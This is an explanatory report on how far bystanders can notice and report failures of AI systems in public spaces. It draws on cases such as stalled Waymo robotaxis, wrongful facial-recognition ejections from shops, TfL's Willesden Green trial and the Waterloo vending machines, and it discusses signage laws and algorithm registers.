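# Whether members of the public can notice and report failures of AI systems in public spaces

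## Background: observers, failures and the steps from fault to report

AI systems now drive taxis, compare faces with watchlists, check people for weapons and issue fines in streets, shops and transport. When one fails, the people closest to it are usually pedestrians, shoppers or other drivers, who are neither required nor trained to look for faults. Whether they can detect a fault, report it and get it corrected depends heavily on the type of fault.

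A woman spent 50 minutes at an intersection behind two robotaxis (driverless taxis) run by the American company Waymo. The cars did not move when the light turned green, and she eventually called the police, according to Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*. She needed no technical knowledge to see that something was wrong.

A woman whom the BBC calls Sara met a different kind of fault in a branch of Home Bargains, a British discount chain. In the BBC's *'I was misidentified as shoplifter by facial recognition tech'* (2024), she said that within a minute of her walking in, a shop worker told her that she was a thief and had to leave. Staff searched her bag, led her out and told her she was banned from every shop that used the same system. The system was Facewatch, which compares shoppers' faces with a watchlist of suspected thieves, and the company later wrote to her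 and acknowledged an error. Anyone else in the shop would have seen staff escort a woman out, just as they would have if she had been a thief.

### The systems and the people around them

Vehicles are the most conspicuous AI systems in public spaces. Waymo's cars had reached 15 US cities by August 2026, according to *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026), and delivery robots and drones carry food and parcels in some places. Faults in these vehicles can be easy to notice. In July 2026, for example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, pressed developers about driverless cars that obstruct fire trucks and ambulances (Leong, 2026, *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*).

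Both police and shops use facial recognition. For live facial recognition, London's Metropolitan Police park a van with cameras on its roof, compare the faces of people walking past with a watchlist, and send officers to speak to anyone who matches. In shops, the system alerts staff to a match. The supermarket chain Sainsbury's had the facial recognition system Facewatch running in 55 stores by July 2026 and planned to add it to up to 150 more before Christmas, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026).

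Some stadiums and schools have weapons scanners at their entrances. Software estimates from sensor readings whether a person walking through has a gun or a knife, then signals a guard. Enforcement cameras photograph vehicles, software identifies drivers who are speeding or holding a phone, and the fine comes later by post. Traffic-control systems adjust signal timings from sensor data, so a pedestrian may experience a fault only as a longer wait at the kerb. Taylor, Marres and colleagues (2025) observed in *Reciprocity Deficits* that many passers-by do not know that AI is used in the street at all.

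The operator is the company or public body that runs an AI system in a public space, such as Waymo or the shop. A user is someone who has chosen the service, such as a robotaxi passenger. An affected person is someone the system makes a decision about or against, such as Sara. A bystander is someone near the system who neither uses nor runs it, such as the woman stuck behind the two Waymos.

These groups differ in the information they have for finding faults. An operator has logs and recordings, and a passenger has an account and a record of the trip. A bystander has no account, log or screen and must judge from what the machine does in front of them. Affected persons often have little more information than bystanders. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), staff removed Warren Rajah from a Sainsbury's in south London, and he ended up sending Facewatch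 his passport and a headshot to establish that he was not on any list.

Detection errors are either false positives, where the system raises an alarm or match it should not have, or false negatives, where it fails to raise one it should have. When the system controls a vehicle, both tend to show in how the vehicle moves. A car may brake because it mistakes a drifting plastic bag for an obstacle, or try to drive down a closed lane because it fails to detect the closure. On 6 November 2026, a Waymo on a California freeway edged towards a gap beside patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and officers closed the gap. Video of the encounter, shot from the front row of waiting cars, drew more than 3.3 million views, according to Potter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. Later that month, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over their handling of closed freeway lanes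 and of intersections under manual control, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

A false positive from a face scanner sends an officer or a shop worker towards somebody, which people nearby can see. In a false negative, a wanted person walks past the camera and nothing happens, as with nearly everybody else who passes.

Even the rate of false positives depends on what the errors are divided by. In 2024 the Metropolitan Police told the BBC that their cameras misidentified about one in every 33,000 people who walked by, while one in 40 alerts was false. Both figures can be right, and together they imply roughly one alert for every 825 passers-by. For someone an officer has just stopped, the relevant figure is one in 40. Neither figure includes the people the cameras missed. Facewatch claims an accuracy of 99.98%, according to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused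 of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026). An error rate of 0.02% would mean ten mistakes in 50,000 alerts if it applies to alerts, or 200 in a million scanned faces if it applies to everyone scanned.

Not every wrongful ejection is a false positive. In Rajah's case, Sainsbury's said that the alert concerned somebody else and that staff had approached the wrong man. A B&M store in Cardiff barred Byron Long for an alleged theft on an earlier visit, when he had in fact paid for a packet of cat treats. Facewatch blamed human error there too. The system probably recognised Long correctly, and the mistake was probably the accusation that put him on the list. SmarterArticles notes that other customers watched staff eject Rajah. They could not have told whether the system had made a false match or staff had mishandled a correct one.

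Even after an incident, outsiders can disagree about whether the system or a person made the mistake. In August 2026 staff at a Sainsbury's in Dulwich, south London, ejected a shopper named Matt Arnold, and the chain suspended facial recognition there. The OECD incident monitor's AI-generated summary, *Sainsbury's Suspends Facial Recognition AI After Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation* (2026), recorded a wrong identification by the system. The campaign group Big Brother Watch likewise wrote in *Sainsbury’s pause live facial recognition in one shop following an error* (2026) that an innocent man had been wrongly flagged. But the supermarket said that an employee had mishandled a correct alert, according to the Russian trade outlet Sostav's *Британский магазин приостановил ИИ-распознавание лиц после обвинения покупателя в краже* (2026).

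### Eyes on the street

Writers on cities have long hoped that ordinary people will catch what goes wrong around them. Planners use the term "natural surveillance" for the watching that people do simply by being present in a street or building, without being assigned to it. Its best-known advocate was the American writer Jane Jacobs. In *The Death and Life of Great American Cities*, Jacobs (1961) argued that the police are necessary, but that the peace on city pavements is kept mainly by "an intricate, almost unconscious, network of voluntary controls" among the people who live there, work there or pass through.

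Jacobs named three qualities of a street that can do this. It has a clear line between public and private space, so that people know which area needs watching. It has "eyes upon the street", belonging to "natural proprietors" such as residents and shopkeepers, in buildings that face the street. And it has people on the pavement fairly continuously, who also keep watch and give those indoors something to look at.

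One of Jacobs's examples closely resembles fault reporting. She was waiting for a bus on the Lower East Side of Manhattan when a woman opened a third-floor window and shouted down that the bus did not run there on Saturdays. The woman could see the stop, knew the timetable, realized the stranger was making a mistake, and felt entitled to shout. Jacobs held that watching is more fundamental than acting, because no one can act without it, but she added that acting usually requires some confidence in one's standing in the street and in the support one would get.

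Another of Jacobs's stories is more awkward for the theory. She saw a man trying to get a resisting girl of eight or nine to go with him. The butcher's wife came out and stood near him with folded arms, the delicatessen owner stood on the other side, and within minutes neighbours had surrounded the man without his knowing it. He was the girl's father, so the neighbours had noticed at once but produced a false positive of their own.

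The architect Oscar Newman turned the idea into a design method in *Defensible Space* (1972). He started from Pruitt-Igoe, a public housing project of 2,740 units in St. Louis that he watched decline while teaching in the city. Newman (1996) recalled in *Creating Defensible Space* that landings shared by two families were clean and well kept, while corridors shared by 20 families, and lobbies and lifts shared by 150, were a disaster. Carr Square Village, a row-house complex across the street with what he called an identical population, stayed full and trouble-free. He concluded that the more people share a space, the less each feels a right to control it, and the harder it is for neighbours to reach even an unspoken "accord about acceptable behavior".

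Two neighbouring estates are weak evidence, but Newman also had figures in which crime in shared indoor spaces was about seven times as high in high-rises as in three-storey walk-ups. According to Urban Omnibus' *Do You Feel Secure?*, his theory drew on the bystander effect, the finding that people in a group are less likely to step in than a person alone. The US housing department credits his 1972 book with signalling the start of crime prevention through environmental design, a new branch of criminology. Its practitioners place lobbies where people outside can see into them, keep sight lines open between streets and playgrounds, and light paths at night. Newman cautioned that a good view does not guarantee that residents will respond to what they see.

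Natural surveillance therefore assumes that people are present, can see the event, share some knowledge of what is normal, and are willing to act. The first assumption usually holds for AI systems, since most of them work where people are. A robotaxi that stalls before dawn is an exception. The one beating that Jacobs knew of on her own street also happened when few people were around, after the bar had closed.

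Observers' need to see what is happening is a much bigger problem. Jacobs described a housing project in Brooklyn where tenants used the open balcony-corridors as porches and picnic grounds. Those corridors had no crime or vandalism, but the enclosed fire stairs of the same buildings had a great deal. Many tenants were close by, but they could not see into the stairs and so could do nothing about it. Onlookers can see even less of a face match, because it takes place in software.

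Robotaxis are new, and people need time to learn what is normal for them. A car that waits at a green light may be stuck, or it may have detected a cyclist whom the driver behind cannot see. People are also less willing to act, because few feel any ownership of a machine that belongs to a distant company. Motor1 quoted the complaint "Who can I yell at" from the 50-minute wait. In a shop, people can complain to the staff, but those same staff are acting on the alert.

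*Eyes on the Street*, a student-journal article, explains that people watching a street prevent crime partly through deterrence, since a criminal who expects to be seen should be less inclined to offend. Deterrence does not carry over to AI systems, because faulty software does not behave better when people are looking at it. Public watching can improve an AI system only if what people see reaches someone who can change the system or its use.

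### From fault to report

For that to happen, the fault has to leave a perceptible sign. Someone then has to notice the sign, recognise it as a fault rather than normal operation, and report it. Somebody also has to receive the report and act on it. For the woman at the window, all of this took under a minute because the person who needed the correction was standing below her. A bystander to an AI failure usually has to reach an organisation elsewhere.

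A simple formula describes the process as far as the report:

P(reported) = v × [1 − (1 − q)^N]

Here v, the visible share, is the fraction of a system's failures that leave a sign an observer could perceive. N is the number of witnesses, and q is the chance that a given witness notices a visible failure, recognises it and reports it. Each witness has a 1 − q chance of not reporting, so if witnesses act independently, the chance that all N stay silent is (1 − q)^N and the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Multiplying this by v accounts for the failures that nobody could have perceived.

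To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that half of witnesses notice a visible failure, 40% of those recognise it as a failure, and 10% of those report it. Then q = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. With 50 witnesses, the bracketed term is 0.64, so the chance of a report is 0.64v. The table applies this to two invented systems, one whose failures are nearly always visible (v = 0.9) and one whose failures are rarely visible (v = 0.05).

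| Witnesses (N) | Chance of a report, v = 0.9 | Chance of a report, v = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 57% | 3.2% |
| 200 | 88% | 4.9% |

More witnesses greatly increase the chance of a report in the middle column. In the right-hand column, that chance can never exceed v, however large or conscientious the crowd. A publicity campaign or a better reporting app raises q, and a busier street raises N, but only a change in what the system or its operator reveals can raise v.

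Real witnesses are not independent, so the formula mostly overestimates the chance of a report. People at the same corner have their view blocked by the same van and share the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose half of the visible failures are so puzzling that nobody ever reports them (q = 0), while for the other half q = 0.04. The average q is still 0.02, but with 50 witnesses the chance of a report falls from 0.64v to about 0.44v. If each person also assumes somebody else has already called, q falls as the crowd grows.

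Witnesses also differ in what they know and in how much reason they have to report it. Sara knew that she had never stolen anything, which no onlooker in the shop could have known, so she could judge whether the accusation was false better than any number of bystanders. When a face scanner misses someone on its watchlist, the person best placed to know is the one it missed, who has little reason to report it.

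## Why many AI systems cannot be seen working or failing

A passer-by can tell that an AI system has failed only if they know four things: that the equipment is there, that software is interpreting what it picks up, what the software decided, and what it should have decided. All four are fairly clear when a robotaxi stalls at a green light. With most other systems in streets, shops and stations, at least one is hidden, so the public can see a smaller share of their failures.

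### Equipment, software, decisions and standards

Equipment can be out of sight. Taylor and colleagues found that in Logan, an Australian city where Google's sister company Wing delivers food by drone, the drones' loading bases stand behind barbed wire and newly built walls. An observer would have to know where to look and what such equipment looks like. Even then, they may not be able to tell whether it works. In *What can AI learn from the street?*, Marres (2024) describes a participant in the same research project who was not sure whether a sensor in their street still worked after a driver had backed into it.

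AI can also use equipment that people have seen for years. From October 2022 to September 2023, Transport for London (TfL) tested video-analysis software at Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London. The software looked for people on the track, wheelchairs, weapons, litter and fare dodging, among other things. It produced more than 44,000 alerts, according to *Smart Stations*, TfL's later review of the trial. The video came from the station's existing cameras, which were about 20 years old and had stayed in the same positions throughout. Because the cameras looked the same as before, passengers could not tell from them that software was analysing the video.

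The software's decisions appeared on a desktop computer and a tablet in the station office. Station staff did not receive alerts about fare dodging, because TfL and the unions were worried about violence at the gates. Passengers could notice one effect of the system, since staff made many more announcements telling people to step back from the yellow line. But a supervisor watching an ordinary monitor could have made the same announcement, so passengers could not tell that software had prompted it.

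Even someone who saw the alerts would have needed to know the rules behind them to tell which ones were mistakes. The software flagged anyone who sat on a bench for more than ten minutes or stayed over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds. TfL based some of these time limits on how people had behaved before suicide attempts. An alert about a passenger who sat on a bench for 12 minutes waiting for a friend would have been correct under these rules. The software also flagged adults as fare dodgers when they went through the ticket gates with their children, but TfL counted those alerts as errors.

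*CityOS* (2026), a paper on privacy in urban sensing, reports that the American supermarket chain Wegmans collects facial-recognition data without disclosing how long it keeps them. Customers therefore have no stated limit against which to judge the company's conduct. New York's LinkNYC street kiosks had privacy policies but violated them, partly by failing to anonymise the identifiers of people's devices. Anyone can see the kiosks, but a person would need both the policy and the data to detect that breach.

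### Looking for AI in five streets

The AI in the Street project, described by Taylor and colleagues, is the closest study of what people can perceive of such systems. Between February and September 2024, teams of researchers, designers and artists ran five "everyday AI observatories". At most of them, small recruited groups looked for AI in a particular place, then talked about it or drew what they found.

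| Observatory | Place | Who took part | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Historic city centre | Local government staff in planning and technology | Walks about access for disabled people, then a discussion |
| Coventry | Holyhead Road, a test site for automated vehicles | Residents and a local arts company | A group "sensing walk", then a diagramming workshop |
| Edinburgh | Leith Walk, a long street of homes and shops | Residents, street users, public-service and creative-sector staff | Walks, shared photographs and maps, and a large black box that invited passers-by to write on cards |
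| Logan | Drone delivery area | Residents and small-business owners and workers | Interviews, collected stories and a documentary film |
| London | Three sites in the centre and east | Residents and artists | Workshops with role play and drawing |

In Coventry, the walkers saw boxes high up on lampposts and traffic lights that belong to the data network for automated-vehicle tests, but they had little to say about them. One complained that the cameras "do not communicate with us, they are above our heads, literally". Taylor and colleagues call this designed invisibility, meaning that the equipment's position and shape keep people from noticing it, in addition to whatever makes machine learning hard to understand. Holyhead Road already had notices about its speed cameras and number-plate readers, but the walkers still felt left out.

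The study's main concept, the "reciprocity deficit", comes from a reading of Jane Jacobs. People on Jacobs's street could see, greet and question those who watched them. People recorded by a sensor on a lamppost cannot see whoever uses the data or get an answer from them. A Coventry resident compared the vehicle trial with Google Street View: "They observe but are unobservable themselves." In Edinburgh, a participant, Suzanne, pointed out that if someone attacked a woman at a bus stop, nobody would be watching the camera and sending help, and staff would look at the footage afterwards. Because of this deficit, someone who suspects a fault often has nobody in the street to ask.

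Participants also felt that the benefits went elsewhere. Logan residents had liked the drones at first, but soured on them when Wing dropped small local shops in favour of large chains. Many still had ideas for better uses, such as a drone version of meals on wheels. According to the University of Warwick's *AI innovation missing the mark for local communities* (2025), the organisers noticed that residents became more curious and confident once invited to look for AI. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train observers, but the project had no comparison group and judged confidence only by the researchers' impressions.

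A study of this kind can show how people make sense of AI in a street and what words they use for it. The participants were looking for AI, often with researchers beside them, and still struggled to say which objects used it, so ordinary passers-by are unlikely to do better. But the study cannot show what proportion of the public is unaware of AI in the street, or whether Coventry differs from Edinburgh, because the groups were small and hand-picked and each team chose its own methods. Taylor and colleagues had aims similar to those of earlier street projects that did not try to generalise about a population.

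The study also did not test whether people can detect faults. Nobody staged a failure or asked participants to tell a working sensor from a broken one. The closest example was on the commuter road, where observers saw numerous cars making U-turns and suspected a GPS error, according to AI in the Street's *Research Findings*. One driver might have missed this pattern, but the observers' explanation for it remained a guess.

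### Secrecy, technical literacy and machine learning

Researchers usually call this problem opacity. The philosophy blog post *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016) explains three sources of it that Jenna Burrell distinguished that year. The people who run a system may conceal how it works, to protect a trade secret or to stop others gaming it. Even if they publish the code, most people cannot read it. And even experts may not understand a machine-learning system, because it has formed its own rules from what Burrell put at "billions or trillions of data examples". Independent auditors or changes to secrecy laws could deal with concealment, and education or specialist journalists could help people who cannot read code. Opacity that comes from machine learning itself would require a different design.

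All three concern the step between input and output. The post assumes that people mostly know what data go into a system and can find out or infer how it has classified them. That is reasonable for a loan applicant but often wrong for a bystander. A passenger who sat on a bench at Willesden Green for ten minutes had no reason to think that a system was using this as input, and never saw the output.

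The mechanism matters much less when the outcome is visible. In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that people can always understand software at a higher level, through its design goals or through its inputs, outputs and outcomes. A driver stuck behind a robotaxi, for example, judges it by its outcome. Kroll attributes opacity to the power that a system's controllers have over the people it affects, and does not accept complexity as an excuse. This argument is more useful to an auditor, who can demand test results covering thousands of cases, than to a bystander, who usually sees one outcome and sometimes none.

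Secrecy therefore seems the most important of Burrell's three sources for a bystander, but some secrets matter much more than others. Publishing the 30-second rule or displaying alerts on the platform would have helped many more passengers at Willesden Green than publishing the software's source code, which would have helped almost none. A reasonable objection to full disclosure is that it can help people game the system. The software mostly worked only inside areas that TfL had marked out in each camera's view, and a map of those areas would also have helped fare dodgers avoid detection.

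Technical literacy appears to help less than one might expect, since knowing how a neural network learns does not reveal what is inside a particular grey box. The 18 participants in the three London workshop sessions were generally comfortable with technology, but most had limited awareness of how much AI is in use in the street, according to AI in the Street's *London Observatory*, which calls its findings anecdotal. Even a participant with expert knowledge described AI systems as opaque, from how their designers define the problem to what happens to the data.

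Machine learning affects bystanders mainly by making a system's performance hard to predict from one observation. The Willesden Green software could not tell an e-scooter from a child's scooter, and TfL eventually switched that alert off. Direct sunlight on a camera also interfered with detection, so someone who saw the system work correctly on a dull morning would have learned little about how it performed in bright sun.

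### Faults that leave a single observer nothing to see

A false negative looks like any other moment without an alert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one passer-by in 10,000 is on a police watchlist and that the cameras miss 30% of the people on it. When somebody walks past and no alert follows, the chance that the system has missed someone on the watchlist is about 3 in 100,000. If the police had switched the cameras off, the chance would be 10 in 100,000. Nobody could tell whether the cameras were on or off by watching people go by without an alert.

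Operators can also have trouble noticing failures. Early in the Willesden Green trial, one of the system's two graphics processors was not working, and expected alerts failed to appear. The project team noticed only after a few days. To find fare dodgers the software had missed, TfL had people watch several hours of recorded video and note each one. To test whether alerts arrived, it also staged incidents in which staff fell over on the stairs and a police officer carried a machete and a handgun through the closed station. Bystanders cannot run either check, so a passenger may see someone jump over a ticket gate but cannot tell whether the software registered it.

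Other faults only slightly change an average. At a pedestrian crossing, for example, people might wait anywhere from zero to 70 seconds, depending on when they arrive, with an average wait of 35 seconds. If a fault in the signal software added four seconds to that average, no one could detect this from a single wait, because regular users would often have waited longer than 39 seconds before the fault.

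Somebody could detect the change by timing enough waits. If δ is the size of the shift and σ the standard deviation, the number needed is roughly

n = (2.8 × σ / δ)²

The 2.8 follows the usual convention of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. Here n = (2.8 × 20 / 4)² = 196. A commuter who crossed twice every working day and timed every wait would need almost five months to collect that many, and would also have to know the old average. If 5,000 people use the crossing daily, the fault adds about five and a half hours a day to their combined waiting time.

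Miscounting is even harder to catch. Taylor and colleagues describe how the Cambridge group came across a sensor box that counted pedestrians and also got in their way. Anyone could see the obstruction, but to check the count, an observer would have to count pedestrians by hand and obtain the machine's figure for the same period. The council could use such counts to justify new street layouts or street furniture. If the software missed one wheelchair user in five, the result might be a badly planned pavement some years later, which people would have no obvious reason to connect with the box.

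Uneven error rates are also hard to notice, because each individual event looks normal. Suppose a weapons scanner at a stadium wrongly stops 6% of people from one group and 3% from another. Neither a spectator nor the innocent person being searched can tell from that one search that the rates differ. Detecting the difference would take around 750 people from each group, by the same statistical convention, and a record of who set off the alarm and who was carrying a weapon. Explaining each decision to the person concerned would not solve this. Kroll makes the same point against an individual right to explanation, which in his view sidesteps questions of fairness between groups.

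### The vending machines at Waterloo

Occasionally a fault reveals a system that nobody nearby knew about. In February 2024 Lucas Di Pietro, an engineering student at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, passed a snack machine displaying the message "Invenda.Vending.FacialRecognition.App – Application Error". He posted a photograph to an unofficial student forum with 96,000 members, according to the students' accounts, which the university later published.

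Other students then investigated. One turned off the lights around the machine, shone a phone torch at a suspicious pinhole and looked for the reflection of a lens. The student found matching holes in other machines, taped one over to test whether the machine still detected people approaching, and concluded that the hole held a camera. Another found sales brochures describing the data the machines could collect. River Stanley, a computer science student, obtained statements from the companies involved and wrote the story for the student publication mathNEWS. "We wouldn't have known if it weren't for the application error," Stanley told reporters in CTV News' *'Facial recognition' error message on vending machine sparks concern*. Students blocked the holes with chewing gum and sticky notes. The software was off by the end of February, and the machines left the campus in March.

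The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint PX24-00001* (2025) describes 29 vending machines that had been in place at a university since December. Their software searched a continuous video stream for faces, estimated each person's age and gender, and attached the estimates to the record of any sale. It recorded "unknown" for at least a fifth of transactions, and the confidence level for the rest was 60–80%. The estimates went to the manufacturer's cloud service. If the software had repeatedly classified a 20-year-old woman as a 50-year-old man, she would have had no way of knowing.

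The commissioner's office found the collection of facial images unlawful because selling snacks did not require it and the university had given no notice. The university had not known about the face analysis until the machine malfunctioned, and the company that serviced the machines was apparently unaware of it too. University staff had skipped a risk assessment because they believed the machines would handle only payment data. During the investigation, the university named the wrong software supplier, and the commissioner's office revised its published report after that supplier objected.

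The students were right that something was wrong, but the message on the screen was partly misleading about the problem, since facial recognition normally means identifying a person. The investigation found no evidence that the vendors had kept the face images or used them beyond the brief capture the software needed to make its estimates. The commissioner's office held that even this capture counted as collecting personal information. Settling the question took about 18 months and required technical manuals and a close reading of the statute.

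The discovery also depended a lot on luck. The program crashed on a screen that faced the public, it had a name anyone could understand, and the person who saw it was on a campus full of students able to investigate. A crash that left the screen blank would probably have looked like any other broken vending machine. The crash did little harm, and the unlawful collection took place while the software was running as its makers intended. CTV News recalled an earlier Canadian case in which cameras inside shopping-mall information kiosks had captured more than five million images of shoppers without their knowledge. The commissioner's office noted that, without any notice at Waterloo, people had no chance to avoid the machines or stay out of range of their cameras.

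## Signs, registers, maps and vehicle markings

If the vending machines at Waterloo had carried notices, students would have known from the first day that the machines analysed faces, but the notices would not have shown them when the software had misjudged someone's age or gender.

Signs, online registers, vehicle markings and volunteers' maps all make AI systems easier to notice. To report a fault, people also need to know when a system has gone wrong and whom to tell, and most of these methods help less with that.

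| Method | Does it reveal the system? | Does it help people recognise a fault? | Does it show where to report one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition sign at a shop entrance | Yes, to people who read it | No | Often not |
| Data protection notice for cameras | Reveals the camera, but not always the software | Rarely | Gives a contact for data queries |
| Sign with icons and a QR code | Yes | Slightly, by stating the purpose | Usually, through a web page |
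| Algorithm register | Yes, to people who look it up | Rarely | Sometimes, but vaguely |
| Light or number on a vehicle | Yes | Slightly, by showing that software is driving | Identifies the vehicle, but seldom a contact |
| Volunteer map | Shows where equipment is | No | No |

### Legal duties to put up a notice

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required anyone who runs an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system to inform the people exposed to it, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Biometric categorisation systems sort people by traits such as age or gender. The Act prescribes no format, but the Commission gives the example of a visible notice at each entrance to a room where cameras assign visitors to age groups. The notice does not have to explain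 why the system is there, although data protection law may require that. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*.

The Waterloo machines would probably have needed such a notice in Europe, but a camera that only checks shoppers against a watchlist probably would not, because it identifies people rather than sorting them into categories. Article 50 also covers AI systems that interact with people, such as chatbots, but the Commission excludes biometric recognition from that part because scanning a face involves no exchange with the person. Emotion recognition and categorisation systems need no notice where the law permits their use to detect or investigate crime.

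Another provision, Article 26(11), fits watchlist cameras better. It requires operators of high-risk AI systems to tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. But a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's high-risk rules, including this one, for biometric systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to a table by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. For now, the AI Act appears to require a shop to announce a camera that estimates customers' ages but not one that checks them against a watchlist, though data protection law applies to both.

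Data protection notices can be more useful to someone with a complaint. The Jersey Office of the Information Commissioner's *Template* for camera signs has spaces for the operator's name, address and telephone number, an email address for data protection queries, and the purpose of the recording. A shopper wrongly stopped by staff would at least know whom to call. But the legal reasoning behind British camera signs is mainly about consent rather than faults. Lizar and Potter explain in *Towards a Framework of Contextual Integrity* that a person who stays in a place after a sign has told them about the cameras is taken to consent to them.

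New York City has required signs for face recognition in shops since July 2021. A business that collects customers' biometric data must put a clear and conspicuous sign near every customer entrance, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New York City Enacts Biometrics Law for Food and Drink Establishments* (2021). Customers can sue for $500 to $5,000 per violation, though the business has 30 days to correct the problem. The New York City Administrative Code (2021) exempts government agencies, so police cameras don't need a sign.

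The city's consumer protection department said it had no way to enforce the law, according to Gothamist's *Not just Wegmans*. That leaves enforcement to customers, who are unlikely to sue over a missing sign for a system they do not know about.

Even so, the law has revealed some systems to the public. The television station KRDO reported that signs in Wegmans supermarkets in Manhattan and Brooklyn drew so much attention from customers and the media that the company issued a rare public statement. The civil liberties group ACLU argues that the public knows about Wegmans' face recognition only because of the city's law. In 2018 the group asked 20 large American retailers whether they used face recognition on customers, and all but two refused to answer. A sign can therefore inform the public even when most shoppers ignore it, if a journalist reads it and reports on it.

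The NYCLU, the ACLU's New York branch, complains that the Wegmans notice did not specify which tools the store used, how long it kept the data or who else received it. Even a notice with all those details would not help anyone spot a false match.

Some local politicians in New York State have copied the sign law, and others have gone further or want to. Monroe County's legislature voted unanimously in September 2026 to make stores declare if they collect biometric data, according to Fanelli (2026), in *New law will require Monroe County stores to declare use*. Erie County, which includes Buffalo, has banned businesses from collecting such data since June 2026, the law firm Ogletree Deakins reports. In New York City, a bill to ban businesses from identifying customers by their faces had 28 sponsors on the 51-member council in August but lacked the speaker's support, according to Lane (2026),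 in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*.

### How many people read the signs

There is little good evidence on whether people notice such signs. At a Fairway supermarket in Manhattan, a letter-sized sign about biometric data hung just above the shopping baskets, and none of the shoppers who spoke to Gothamist had noticed it. The article does not give the number of shoppers, and a few interviews cannot show how often people miss a sign. But the result fits research on public screens. *Comparing Visual Motion Patterns for Pedestrian Guidance with Multi-Display Signage* (2026) notes that field observations have found that installing a display does not guarantee attention.

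A Dutch study tested whether people could spot the equipment itself. More than 1,500 participants searched a virtual city for 20 data collection points, including a police body camera, a radio mast and a drone. Most found ten, and only a handful found 15 or more, according to early results in NL Times' *Dutch have no idea how much they're watched in cities* (2019). Ordinary pedestrians would probably find fewer, since they wouldn't be looking for them.

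Blind people also cannot read a printed sign by the door, although European notices must meet accessibility requirements. *If sighted people know, I should be able to know* (2022) describes a survey in which 70% to 90% of blind participants, depending on the situation, said they could seldom or never detect that someone was using a camera near them.

People can also see signs for years and still feel uninformed. Of more than 2,000 British adults surveyed, 80% felt ill-informed about how and why cameras were used in their area, according to Security Buyer's *CCTV enjoys 86% public support but call for better monitoring*. A surveillance company helped to commission the survey, but this finding is unflattering to the industry. The walkers in Coventry similarly felt left out in a street with camera notices.

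Designers have tried to make signs more informative. In the Japanese town of Eiheiji, researchers placed nine face sensors in a town hall and a public bathhouse for three months. Their notices marked the area the sensors captured and showed another route for people who did not want to be recorded, according to *An examination of applicability of face recognition sensors in public facilities* (2020). Visitors could tell from the notices whether they were in range, but not whether a sensor had counted them correctly.

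The best-known standard for such signs is Digital Trust for Places and Routines, a free set of icons and sign designs. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, began it in 2019 for a Toronto development that it later abandoned, and the start-up Helpful Places now maintains it. According to the UN telecommunications agency ITU, the signs show what data a technology collects, who collects them and why, and a QR code links to a page where people can ask questions and leave comments. Washington planned to include an email address and online surveys on that page, according to Govlaunch's *Washington, DC is launching a four-month pilot*. Calgary has also tested the standard, according to the City of Calgary's *Digital Trust for Places & Routines (DTPR) Pilot*.

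Pilots in Washington, Boston, the Canadian town of Innisfil and the French region of Angers used 48 signs for 13 technologies. Almost 1,400 people used the QR codes on the signs, Cities Today reported, citing Helpful Places. That is about 29 people per sign. The figures don't include the number of passers-by, so we can't calculate what share of them scanned a code. If 10,000 people had walked past each sign, about 0.3% would have scanned it.

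None of these surveys and pilots measured whether signs lead people to report more faults. A city could test this cheaply by putting a contact number on a randomly chosen half of its sensor boxes and comparing how many faults people report in each half.

A contact number on the equipment might help considerably with faults that people can see. In the earlier example with 50 witnesses, 10% of the people who recognised a fault reported it. If a contact number doubled that to 20%, the chance of at least one report would rise from 57% to 78% for the system whose failures are nearly always visible, but only from 3.2% to 4.4% for the system whose failures are rarely visible.

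### Algorithm registers

An algorithm register is a public online database of the software that government bodies use, and it can hold far more detail than a sign. According to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026), Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020, and a later survey counted 34 in the EU. Because these registers cover public administration, a supermarket's face recognition would not normally appear in one.

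Many public systems are also missing from registers. Peljto and colleagues cite a study that found more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. The early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers left out sensitive uses such as predictive policing. The AI Act provides for an EU database of high-risk systems, but police systems will go into a section that the public cannot see. AI may therefore be analysing a camera's video even if a resident finds no entry for the camera.

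*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, August 2026) examined what outsiders can learn from an existing register entry. The register, from a Dutch city given a pseudonym in the study, listed 18 systems in use and two that the city had retired, one of which had monitored improper waste disposal. The researchers chose the entry for Avola, a tool that applies legal rules to help caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits.

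Eight people took part: four municipal staff, two from an ombudsman's office, which handles citizens' complaints about the city, and two from civil society organisations. The researchers drew a map of Avola and its oversight, mainly from the register entry. In two three-hour workshops, six of the eight then marked what was missing or unclear. The researchers used their comments to work out how an error might go uncorrected, for example when a caseworker accepts a wrong recommendation and the applicant's complaint never reaches the developer.

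They concluded that the information in the register was too abstract to be meaningful to outsiders. A member of the ombudsman's staff said that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The entry recorded that the city had assessed data protection and fundamental rights, but not who had taken part or what the results were. It also referred to a complaints procedure, but a legal adviser from one of the civil society organisations could not tell how the city would handle a complaint.

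The full rights assessment was not in the register, but the city let the researchers read it. City staff, asked which error measures the city used, had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it", so publishing the whole document would not have given outsiders an error rate.

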